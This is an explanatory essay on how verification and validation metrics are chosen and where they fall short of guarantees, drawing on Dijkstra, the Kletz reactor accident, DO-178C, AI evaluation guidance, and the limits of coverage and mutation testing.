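# How verification and validation metrics are chosen, and where they fall short of guarantees

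## What verification, validation and their metrics are

Engineers verify and validate a software system before they trust it. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, a statement of what it must and must not do that is precise enough to check against. Validation means checking that the system meets the need it was built to meet, in the conditions where people will use it. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

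A team doing verification or validation can always run one more test or interview one more user, so someone has to decide when to stop, and that decision often relies on a number. A metric is a defined quantity, computed from tests, proofs or operation, that serves as evidence for a claim about the system. Examples are the share of a program's statements that the tests have run (one form of structural coverage), the hours a system has operated without failing, and an AI model's score on a set of questions. A threshold is the value of the metric that separates passing from failing.

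The definitions of verification and validation are less settled than Boehm's questions suggest. Lecture slides from UC Irvine reproduce the formal definitions in the same 1984 article, which define validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its software requirements. This is narrower than Boehm's own question, because a product can comply with every written requirement and still be the wrong product. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) noted that industry had numerous competing definitions and that new terms from NASA added to the confusion. A report that a system "has passed validation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the assessors compared it with.

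*A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) distinguishes verification, which compares one description of a system with another, from validation, which compares a description or the running system with what people actually need. In verification, engineers can check a detailed design against the overall design, then use the detailed design as the specification for checking the program code. A good specification leaves no room for dispute about whether a particular behaviour is acceptable, but a comparison with needs always involves human judgement. Validation also depends on the system's purpose: NASA defines the validation of requirements in terms of "a specific intended use or application", and evidence that a system suits one use may be weak evidence that it suits another.

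### A reactor that followed its instructions

A chemical accident shows how much the results of verification and validation can differ. Kletz (1981), in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter for the chemical industry, described a batch reactor controlled by a computer. The program had a general rule for faults, which was to leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser when a signal indicated a low oil level in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held its controls, so the flow stayed low. The operators checked the gearbox and found that the oil level was normal, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve lifted and the reactor's contents escaped into the air.

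Nancy Leveson, a researcher in software safety, later used the accident as an example, and Shaw (2026) retells it in simplified form in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, with a catalyst valve in place of the cooling water. In this version, the accident happens because two groups understood "controlled variables" differently. The system engineers took the term to mean conditions in the reactor, such as temperature and pressure, while the programmers took it to mean values that the software sets, such as the position of a valve. In the accident as Kletz described it, keeping the temperature steady would have required more cooling water, but the valve was held steady, so the flow could not increase.

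Suppose a tester who shared the programmers' reading of the specification had checked this program beforehand. The tester sends a false low-oil signal, sees the valves stay put, hears the alarm and records a pass. The pass is correct because the program does what the programmers understood the specification to require. Verification therefore succeeds even though validation fails. A thousand more tests of the same kind would also pass, because the tester would compare the valves' behavior with the same mistaken expectation each time.

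Kletz, though, described no misunderstanding between engineers and programmers in his newsletter. He blamed a single instruction that covered every fault in every phase of the process, and a design team that had carried out a hazard study of the plant but treated the computer as a black box. It is hard to say how much of the confusion over two words really happened and how much a teacher added to sharpen the story.

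The two versions call for different remedies. Defining "controlled variable" would have fixed an ambiguous specification, but not a bad rule that everybody understood. For a bad rule, the team would have needed to follow Kletz's recommendation to go through the possible deviations (less flow, more temperature, a lost signal), ask precisely what the computer would do in each, and work out the consequences in the plant. Kletz did prescribe exhaustive testing for errors in the application software, but more testing against the rule could not have shown that the rule was wrong.

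Software that fails its specification can also serve its users better than a correct version. Shaw reports the experience of an engineer whose software measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. When other teams had found a bug in this data and compensated for it, fixing the bug skewed their results.

### Oracles, faults and failures

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is right. It can be a table of known answers, a second program, a rule taken from the specification or a person looking at a screen. An oracle is easy to provide for a program that adds two numbers. For a program that summarises a legal contract, the oracle may be a lawyer, and two lawyers may disagree. The count of passed tests is too high if the oracle accepts wrong outputs and too low if it rejects right ones.

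A fault is a defect in the system itself, such as a wrong or missing piece of code. A failure occurs when the running system does something it should not, or omits something it should do. A fault can exist for a long time without causing a failure. At a NATO-sponsored software engineering conference in October 1969, Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory described an error in a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Neither the compiler's writers nor the product tests had found the error, which the Vienna group discovered when it applied a formal method to the way the compiler allocated storage. When another participant asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, Lucas replied that nobody knows. A third participant pointed out that they become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

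Tests and operating records reveal failures, which engineers trace back to faults. A metric based on these records therefore provides no direct information about a fault that no input has yet triggered.

A metric can also measure something different from what its threshold specifies. Shaw proposes that engineers record four things for each property that matters: the attribute, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. In Shaw's example, the attribute is latency, the delay before a system responds, which must be at most 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. A benchmark gives 8±2 milliseconds with high credibility, and observation gives 9±5 with low credibility. The benchmark's range ends at the limit and the observed range extends to 14, so whether the system appears to meet the limit depends on which figure one believes. Neither figure is the share of responses that arrive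 within 10 milliseconds, so someone still has to infer whether the system meets the requirement.

### What a test can show

The best-known remark about the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". The notes date from August 1969 (the 1970 text is a second edition), and the same sentence appears in his working paper *Structured programming* from that month. He later made the point at the NATO conference, where Alan Perlis had suggested that a number of well-chosen test cases would exhaust the testing problem. The conference report prints Dijkstra's comment directly after Perlis's: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

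Dijkstra based the remark on a calculation about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each factor can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so performing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. A tester who can only enter factors and check products can cover only a tiny sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's answer was to argue from the internal structure of the mechanism, which for a program means arguing from its text.

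Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing every one of them proves it correct. Tests can also settle a limited claim, such as that a function works for any date within 10,000 years of today, because a computer can quickly run through all of those dates, about 7.3 million. Pezzè and Young likewise count exhaustive testing as a legitimate proof by cases. Dijkstra's argument holds when there are too many cases to try and the tester does not look inside the program, which is the situation for most software of substantial size.

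### Deterministic programs and deterministic assurance

The multiplier also helps distinguish a deterministic program from deterministic assurance. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same internal state. Deterministic assurance is justified confidence that a property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions.

A working multiplier is deterministic, so if it gives the right product for 3 and 5 today, it will do so tomorrow. One run per case is therefore enough, and an engineer can reproduce any failure. But the result for 3 and 5 gives no information about 3 and 6. Even if all 2^54 cases are repeatable, a tester who has run only a few million of them has no guarantee that the rest are correct.

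Engineers can also have assurance about a system that is not deterministic. Pezzè and Young describe a web service in which many user sessions read and change the same data. The order in which their steps interleave varies from run to run, so identical requests can leave different results. A harmful clash between two sessions may appear only very rarely, which makes testing a weak way to find it. Designers can instead make every session follow two-phase locking, a rule under which a session may acquire no new lock on the data once it has released one. If every session obeys the rule, the result provably matches that of running the sessions one at a time in some order. Nobody can predict which order, but the property holds for all of them. Engineers still have to check that every session follows the rule.

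### Guarantees and rates

A guarantee is a claim that a property holds for every case in a stated range, and it must be true if its stated assumptions are. For the multiplier, the property is that the output equals the product of the two factors, and the range is every pair of 27-bit integers. The assumptions include that the circuit matches its design and that its components still work. The second assumption can fail because, as Dijkstra observed, circuitry is subject to wear and tear. "The multiplier is correct" sounds like a guarantee but doesn't state the range or the assumptions.

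People tend to lose sight of the assumptions first. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a flawed configuration file update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. The company's first analysis, in Shaw's paraphrase, was that it had validated the code in February, that the code had been fine for months, and that the latest release was only data. But the February checks could not establish how the code would behave with a file that did not yet exist.

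When engineers cannot get a guarantee, they can aim for statistical assurance, which is justified confidence that failures are rarer than a stated rate. Pezzè and Young define correctness as consistency with the specification always and in all circumstances, which systems with nontrivial specifications almost never achieve. They define reliability as a statistical approximation to correctness, the likelihood of correct behaviour in expected use. Because reliability depends on expected use, a sample of tests supports a rate only if each kind of input appears in it about as often as in real operation. Engineers call this pattern of frequencies the operational profile. Knowledge of this profile is close to the knowledge that Dijkstra assumed nobody has about the multiplier.

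A very low failure rate does not guarantee correct behavior. A multiplier circuit that gets one pair of factors wrong will rarely fail on random inputs, but it will fail every night if a nightly payroll calculation uses that pair. Small chances of error in individual components also compound. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. For 1,000 components at 99.9% each, with independent errors, that is about 37%.

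Shaw argues that generative AI has moved this choice to the centre of software engineering, because its statistical foundation allows only probabilistic assurances about its results. That seems right for claims about what a model will produce next, but less clearly so for a program it has already written. Such a program is a fixed text, and an engineer can test it or attempt a formal proof about it, as with a program that a person wrote. Shaw's own proposal treats AI-generated components the same way as all others. The designer first decides which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs, and only then picks the techniques.

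## Choosing a metric from the claim it must support

People who must show that a system works often start with a number they already have, such as a test score, and look for a claim it could support. It is safer to start with the claim. For a pedestrian detector in a car, the steps would be:

1. State the claim and where it applies. "The detector works" is too vague to check. "The detector finds pedestrians on city streets, by day and by night, in time for the car to stop" is specific enough to be false.
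2. List the ways the claim could be false. The detector might miss people in the dark, people in wheelchairs or people stepping out from behind a van, or it might find them too late.
3. For each of these, pick a quantity that would change if the claim failed in that way. If the detector could not see in the dark, the share of night-time pedestrians it finds would drop.
4. Set the threshold from the harm that a miss could do, before anyone sees the results.
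5. Record the assumptions, for example that the test streets resemble the ones where the car will drive.

### A detector that scores 99%

Suppose a team tests the detector on 10,000 cases, 100 of which show pedestrians at night. The detector misses all 100 and gets the other 9,900 right, so its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 99%.

To tell whether a metric can reveal a system's limits, one can name the result that would count against the system and check whether the procedure could produce it. Here that result is a failing grade for a detector that misses every pedestrian at night. If the pass mark is 98% accuracy, this fault alone cannot make the detector fail, because night-time pedestrians make up only 1% of the cases. A pass mark of 99.5% would reject this detector but accept one that missed 50 of the 100 night-time pedestrians.

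The usual substitutes for accuracy can also miss this fault. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes accuracy as the most common metric, warns against it when one class is much rarer than another, and suggests the F-score or the geometric mean instead. Whether they would expose the fault depends on the other 9,900 cases. Suppose these consist of 1,900 pedestrians by day and 8,000 scenes with no pedestrian, 2,400 of them at night, and the detector finds 95% of all pedestrians and raises no false alarms. Its F-score, which combines the share of pedestrians it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, is 0.97. The geometric mean of its success rates on scenes with and without pedestrians is also 0.97. Both metrics correct for the rarity of pedestrians overall, but the team needs one that accounts for the rarity of pedestrians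 at night.

A subgroup measure reports the result for each kind of case separately:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 9,900 of 10,000 | 99% |
| Accuracy at night | 2,400 of 2,500 | 96% |
| Pedestrians found, day and night | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% |
| Pedestrians found by day | 1,900 of 1,900 | 100% |
| Pedestrians found at night | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The detector's results still look respectable when the cases are divided by light alone, or when pedestrians are considered alone. Only combining the two shows that it detects no pedestrians in the dark. A worst-case measure reports the lowest subgroup result, here 0%, instead of the average. It would miss this failure if nobody had thought to treat night-time pedestrians as a group, and in general it can miss worse results in any subgroup the team didn't separate.

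Machine learning makes this kind of fault likely. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. If the rare cases become more common, the error rate rises. In the example, if pedestrians at night made up 5% of cases instead of 1%, accuracy would fall to 95% with no change in the detector. The report recommends dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and measuring the error rate in each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm.

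A boundary-seeking measure starts from a case that the detector gets right and changes it until the detector gets it wrong. For example, a tester could photograph a person at the roadside every few minutes as dusk falls and note the light level at which the detector first misses them. This limit can expose a weakness at twilight that dividing the tests into day and night would hide. It is not a failure rate, because the tester was deliberately looking for failures.

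Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends extensive tests around individual inputs for a similar purpose. These tests can find points where a system is much less robust than at neighbouring points, and weak areas at the border of its domain. In one of its examples, a classifier that correctly labels an image as a car should give the same label when a tester rotates the image by 5 degrees. However, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, point out that for an autonomous car, robustness to changes in the weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast. Darkening a daytime photograph on a computer is easy, but it does not reproduce the glare of headlights on a wet road.

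Asking what value of a metric would count against a claim can rule out the metric before anyone collects data. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a page in its software engineering handbook, lists metrics for the complexity of generative AI models, including the number of layers, the number of parameters and the memory a model needs. These metrics help with planning and cost. But the number of layers cannot support the claim that a model finds pedestrians, because no number of layers would count against that claim.

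### Goals, questions and metrics

Software engineers have had a method for deriving metrics from goals since the 1980s. *The Goal Question Metric Approach*, by Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, describes its three levels. A goal specifies a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. Each goal leads to questions whose answers would show whether the team has reached it, and each question leads to the metrics used to answer it. Basili's group developed the method to study defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

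In their worked example, the goal is to improve (purpose) the timeliness (issue) of change-request processing (object) from the project manager's viewpoint. One question is how fast the team processes requests now. Its metrics are the average time, the standard deviation and the percentage of requests that exceed an upper limit. The average alone could look healthy even if a few requests waited for months. Another question is whether staff follow the documented process. Its metrics are the manager's own rating and the percentage of exceptions found in reviews. If many requests bypass the documented process, the average time doesn't measure how fast that process is, though the manager may think it does.

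Basili and colleagues argue that measurement cannot work from the bottom up, because software has too many observable characteristics. A team can count lines of code, defects or hours of effort, but without a goal it can't tell which count to use or how to interpret it. Course notes from Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* likewise attribute the failure of many software metrics programmes to poorly defined or missing objectives.

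The method organises a team's questions but does not ensure that the team asks unwelcome ones. A team that wants to show its detector is ready can write down only questions it expects to answer well, and every metric will still trace back to the goal. The team therefore has to list the ways the claim could be false before it chooses metrics. Basili and colleagues also advise teams to make the most of existing data if it is available and reliable. That saves money, but it encourages the team to choose metrics it already has data for.

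*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates part of this chain. The tool links each user requirement to a technical requirement with a metric and a threshold, and then to tests. If a requirement that needs a test has none, the tool marks it inconclusive, so missing evidence cannot count as a pass.

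In their example, a medical service must not return a diagnosis when image quality falls outside the range its designers intended. The technical requirement is that an input gate rejects images with a blur score above 0.35, and the acceptance criterion is that it rejects 100% of a set of blurred images. A gate that rejected every image would also meet this criterion, so the team needs to measure how many good images get through as well. An image can also be sharp but too dark to diagnose. If the gate accepted it, the gate would still meet the technical requirement, but the service would fail to meet the user's requirement. The links in the tool show that somebody connected the two requirements, but a person still has to judge whether meeting the technical requirement is enough to meet the user's.

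### Setting the threshold from the harm

Safety standards tie the evidence a developer must produce to the damage a failure could do. In aviation, DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and decision, plus MC/DC |
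| B | Hazardous | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Coverage is only part of the evidence, because developers must also meet objectives for planning, requirements and reviews. The total number of objectives falls from 71 at Level A to 26 at Level D.

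IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, sets targets as failure rates. Engineers choose one of its four safety integrity levels based on how much the safety function must reduce the risk. For a function in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than 10^-8, or less than one in about 11,400 years of operation. Because software does not wear out as hardware does, the standard relies instead on lists of software development and testing techniques, which it recommends more strongly at higher levels.

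A high level in either standard is not a measured result. A DO-178C level determines how thorough the work must be, but there is no formula for converting compliance with every Level A objective into a number of hours between failures. IEC 61508 sets a target failure rate for the whole safety function, but following the recommended techniques does not measure whether the software meets it.

The required level of confidence should also change when the use changes. Shaw arranges applications by the consequences of failure and by how likely a person is to notice a problem and step in. She warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and that the required confidence should rise with them. A pedestrian detector that only sounds a warning to an attentive driver needs less evidence than the same detector in a driverless car.

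For a component such as the detector, the threshold also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a fleet of cars meets a million pedestrians at night each year, and its makers decide that the cars may fail to notice at most 100 of them. With no backup, the detector has to find 99.99%. If a radar catches 99% of the people the detector misses, the detector needs to find only 99%, since it would miss 10,000 people and the radar would miss 100 of those. The National Academies describe this as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate of the component, and the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the design. The lower threshold assumes that the radar performs this well on the people the detector misses, but heavy rain might impair both, so the assumption should be recorded with the threshold.

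NASA expects a project to define success criteria and acceptance thresholds for AI systems in an evaluation plan before deployment. The thresholds may be probabilities. A team that chooses a threshold after seeing the results can always pick one the system has met.

### Recording the evidence and comparing techniques

Shaw proposes replacing the idea of a complete, fixed specification with a record, which she calls a credential, that gives each property's value, credibility and source. A credential can start out incomplete, grow as evidence arrives, and hold several estimates of the same property. The source field, which she calls provenance, distinguishes required values from those that have been predicted, measured or proved. It also shows which other values to revisit when one changes.

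A credential for the pedestrian detector would correctly list "accuracy, 99%, high credibility, benchmark", but it would have no measured value for the requirement "pedestrians found at night, at least 99%". The format makes this gap easy to see if someone has written the requirement down. It does not settle how to grade credibility. One engineer could grade a benchmark "high" and another "medium", and two tests that rely on the same mistaken oracle deserve less combined credibility than two independent tests.

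Once designers know which properties need more evidence, they must choose how to get it. Shaw complains that software engineering has no consistent descriptions of its assurance techniques, so nobody can make a principled choice between, say, another month of testing and a partial proof. She proposes a "field guide" that would describe every technique under the same headings: the properties it analyses, the information and skill it requires, its cost, scalability and coverage, the confidence it gives, and the stage of development it suits. Designers could use the guide to estimate how much confidence they can get within their budget, or what it would cost to reach the confidence they need.

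The guide does not exist yet. Shaw points to small comparison tables that practitioners have made for each other, and leaves the catalogue and the method of selection as open problems. The cost and skill headings look easy enough to fill in, but the confidence heading will be much harder because it requires evidence of how well each technique finds real faults, which may vary with the kind of system.

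### Official guidance on AI metrics

Government bodies that advise on AI evaluation mostly recommend the same steps in the same order, and avoid prescribing particular metrics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in 2026. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to decide why they are evaluating, then define exactly what they want to measure, then check that the evaluation measures it. One of its examples is software that screens job applicants. An employer worried about missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of suitable applicants that the software selects. An employer who wants to avoid unsuitable candidates should look at precision, the share of selected applicants who are suitable.

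The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a draft on testing language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The draft begins with objectives and the selection of benchmarks. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (2026) summarises its advice that evaluators document what each benchmark measures and whether it addresses their goal directly or is only a proxy. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a broader draft with a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from an organisation's objectives.

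AESIA's guide is more specific because it supports a law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify any metric or level. The non-binding guide gives six steps: set the robustness requirements and their metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. It also lists reference metrics, from which the provider must select according to the system's purpose and risks.

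In one of AESIA's examples, a system classifies complaints as true or false, and the serious error is to dismiss a true complaint because of a stray keyword. To check for this, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each, and measures how much the classification changes. This test could certainly reveal a problem, but its results may also mislead. A random word can change a complaint's meaning or turn it into nonsense, and random replacement doesn't reproduce how real complaints differ in dialect, spelling and how much they leave out.

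In the last of the six steps, AESIA tells a provider whose system is not robust enough to correct the deficiency and repeat the process until the system reaches the goal. The permitted corrections include new metrics and redesigned experiments. The guide intends for providers to improve the system and test it again, but it also allows them to keep changing the metric until the system passes, a procedure that could never end in rejection. Recording every abandoned metric, with the reason for abandoning it, would let an outsider tell which of the two a provider had done.

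### How people choose metrics in practice

Survey evidence suggests that practice is less orderly. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) report a 2019 survey that asked developers which qualities of their systems they had verified and validated. Of the 36 who answered, 83% had checked performance and 78% correctness, but only 61% had checked robustness, 56% safety and 11% security. Yet of those who answered another question, 45% rated their systems' safety criticality as catastrophic or hazardous. The sample is small, 40% of respondents worked in the space industry, and the survey did not establish why developers checked some qualities and not others. Still, at least some of the systems that were not checked for safety probably had safety claims worth checking.

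Researchers sometimes choose a metric because it is standard in their field. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model, with human spot checks, to extract the metrics from research papers. Papers at CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, favoured AUC-ROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, favoured accuracy. The critique attributes the preference for AUC-ROC at CHIL to the historical use of ranking metrics in healthcare, and the preference for accuracy to a lack of attention to the actual consequences of errors. A standard metric makes results easy to compare, but a hospital choosing a classifier needs to consider the consequences of a missed diagnosis, which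 neither metric includes.

Regulators' past choices can also guide the choice of metric. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI* finds no widely accepted guidelines for selecting a metric, and suggests that software tools could propose the standard one for each field. Its example is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which the US Food and Drug Administration has used. This coefficient combines both kinds of right answer and both kinds of error into one number, where 1 is a perfect score, and the detector that misses every pedestrian at night would score 0.97.

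People who build products on language models often have no accepted metric to adopt. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that they want automated evaluation but rely heavily on human judgement, including their own intuition, user feedback and expert opinion. They begin with qualities they call "fluffy" and try to make them measurable. The study also cites earlier research in which practitioners who distrusted the available metrics took a "kitchen sink" approach and tried everything. Trying many metrics makes it likely that at least one will look good by luck. If 20 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

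The choice of metric also depends on the resources and tools available. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation favours qualities that a machine can score easily, which may be only proxies for the quality of interest. It advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. For AI ethics, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) links existing measures to the hazards and harms they concern, so that teams need not invent measures ad hoc.

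A vendor benefits from metrics on which its product does well. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) draws on a career in technology risk to argue that a vendor's impressive benchmark results may have little bearing on the buyer's intended use. Marks would ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what they did not test. This is one consultant's opinion, not survey evidence, but a buyer can easily put all four questions to a vendor.

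### When a metric becomes a target

Even a well-chosen metric can stop being a good measure once people are rewarded for improving it. This is the popular version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. According to Marks, NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft applies the law to AI evaluation and warns that tuning a system for a benchmark may reveal little about its real-world performance.

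Suppose the detector's makers abandon overall accuracy and promise to find 99% of pedestrians at night. At first the 100 night-time cases are a fair sample, so the score of zero is informative. Retraining the detector on thousands of varied night scenes would improve both the detector and its score. Retraining it on more images from the few streets where the 100 cases were filmed would raise the score more than it improved the detector. Once the detector found some of the 100, the makers could also raise the score without changing the detector, by reclassifying the cases it still missed as "not visible" and dropping them.

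An engineer who tries ten versions of the detector and keeps the one with the best score will tend to pick a version that happens to suit those 100 cases, even with no intent to cheat. Training also optimises a metric, usually the average error, which is how the detector could come to miss pedestrians at night.

Using several metrics reduces the problem, because a trick that improves one will often worsen another. The input gate that rejects every image scores perfectly on blurred images but lets no good ones through. Keeping the test cases hidden from the developers also helps. The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements for verification and validation and collect its own data. This protection weakens each time the developers learn a score and adjust the detector in response, because they learn a little about the hidden cases. The separate team therefore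 has to keep collecting new ones.

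## Measuring how thoroughly tests exercise a program

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a program has enough tests. The most common criteria use structural coverage, which is the fraction of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that a team can calculate coverage even when every test passes. The team most needs the measurement then, because a clean result can mean either good software or weak tests.

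### Statements, branches and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run at least once. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of branches that the tests take. An "if" has one branch for when its condition is true and one for when it is false.

Suppose the controller of an industrial press contains one rule: if the guard is closed, and either the start button is down or the timer has run out, start the motor. A single test in which the motor starts will run every statement, so statement coverage is 100%, but the test doesn't check that an open guard keeps the motor off. Adding a second test with the guard open brings branch coverage to 100%. But if the button is down and the timer is still running in both tests, both would pass even if the programmer had left the timer out of the rule.

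Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. For every condition, it requires two tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Let A mean that the guard is closed, B that the button is down and C that the timer has run out. The rule is then "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Motor starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
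| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFT and TFF only in C. Trying every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests instead of these four. A decision with n conditions has 2^n combinations but can need as few as n + 1 tests for MC/DC, so ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

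The tests can still miss a fault that appears only in the combinations left out. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" instead of "B or C", all four tests would still pass and achieve full MC/DC. The press would fail to start only when the guard was closed, the button was down and the timer had run out.

DO-178C requires MC/DC for Level A software. NASA requires it in full for safety-critical software components, and the European Space Agency requires it for its most critical category. IEC 61508 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 highly recommend it at their strictest levels. MC/DC is rare outside these fields, and Groce and colleagues describe statement and branch coverage as almost the only measures that matter in everyday development.

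### A condition the programmer forgot

Now suppose the requirement also said that the motor must not start while the emergency stop is engaged (D). The rule should be "A and (B or C) and not D", but the programmer forgot "and not D". If the tester runs the same four tests with D false, all of them pass and the coverage tool reports 100% MC/DC, even though the motor can start with the emergency stop engaged.

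Four conditions have 16 combinations, and the program is wrong in the three where A and D are true and at least one of B and C is true. Tests that covered all eight combinations of A, B and C would still miss the fault if D stayed false. Engineers call a missing condition like this a fault of omission. It does not lower the coverage score, because coverage tools count only parts of the code that exists.

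A tester who worked from the requirement would be more likely to find the fault. MC/DC applied to the full rule needs a fifth test, such as TTF with the stop engaged, and the faulty program would fail it. DO-178C therefore has developers derive their tests from requirements, then measure code coverage to see what those tests missed. This process does not help if the requirement leaves out the emergency stop.

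Omissions also occur in mature software. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected real faults from open-source Java programs. In one, a charting library put tooltip text into a web page without first escaping (converting) the characters that have a special meaning in HTML. The repair added a call to an escaping function. Any test that produced a tooltip would have run the faulty line, but only text containing such a character could have revealed the fault.

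### Mutation score

Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the result. A test that runs the press rule but ignores whether the motor starts has the same coverage as one that checks. Mutation testing was designed to measure how well the tests detect faults.

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing "or" with "and", altering a constant or deleting a statement. The tool runs the tests on each mutant, and the tests "kill" the mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Changing "or" to "and" in the press rule stops the motor from starting in test TTF, so that test kills the mutant if it checks the motor. A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change alters the program's internal state, and the difference reaches something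 the test checks.

No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that adds 1 to a counter, starting from 0, and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 does the same thing, because the counter reaches 10 before it can exceed it. Such equivalent mutants should not count against the tests, but no algorithm can identify all of them, and identifying them by hand is slow and error-prone.

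Many researchers therefore count a mutant as equivalent if the project's full set of tests fails to kill it. In Inozemtseva and Holmes's data, the full set for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office documents, killed 17,935 of 27,565 mutants. The set's mutation score is 65% if all the survivors are real misses and 100% if they are all equivalent. The true value is probably in between, so a mutation score means little unless the team also explains how it treated the survivors.

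Mutation testing assumes that programmers write nearly correct code and that tests which catch small faults also catch more complicated ones. It can still miss a condition that the programmer left out. The faulty press rule never checks the emergency stop, and neither does a mutant that only rearranges its three conditions. Tests with D false can therefore kill every non-equivalent mutant of this kind, for a score of 100%, without exposing the missing check.

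### Do higher scores mean more faults found?

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a large program, so researchers test these metrics indirectly. They usually compare many sets of tests, called suites, to see whether those with higher scores also detect more known or artificial faults. Several of the studies use Kendall's τ, a correlation that compares suites in pairs. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs in which the suite with the higher score also detects more faults, minus the share in which it detects fewer. A τ of 0.3 means the higher-scoring suite detects more faults in 65% of pairs and fewer in 35%.

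Inozemtseva and Holmes took the developers' own tests from five Java projects, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests each, 1,000 of 10, and so on up to 3,000 tests where a project had enough, 31,000 suites in all. When they ignored suite size, coverage correlated closely with the share of all mutants killed (τ between 0.79 and 0.95). But larger suites usually run more code and kill more mutants. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85.

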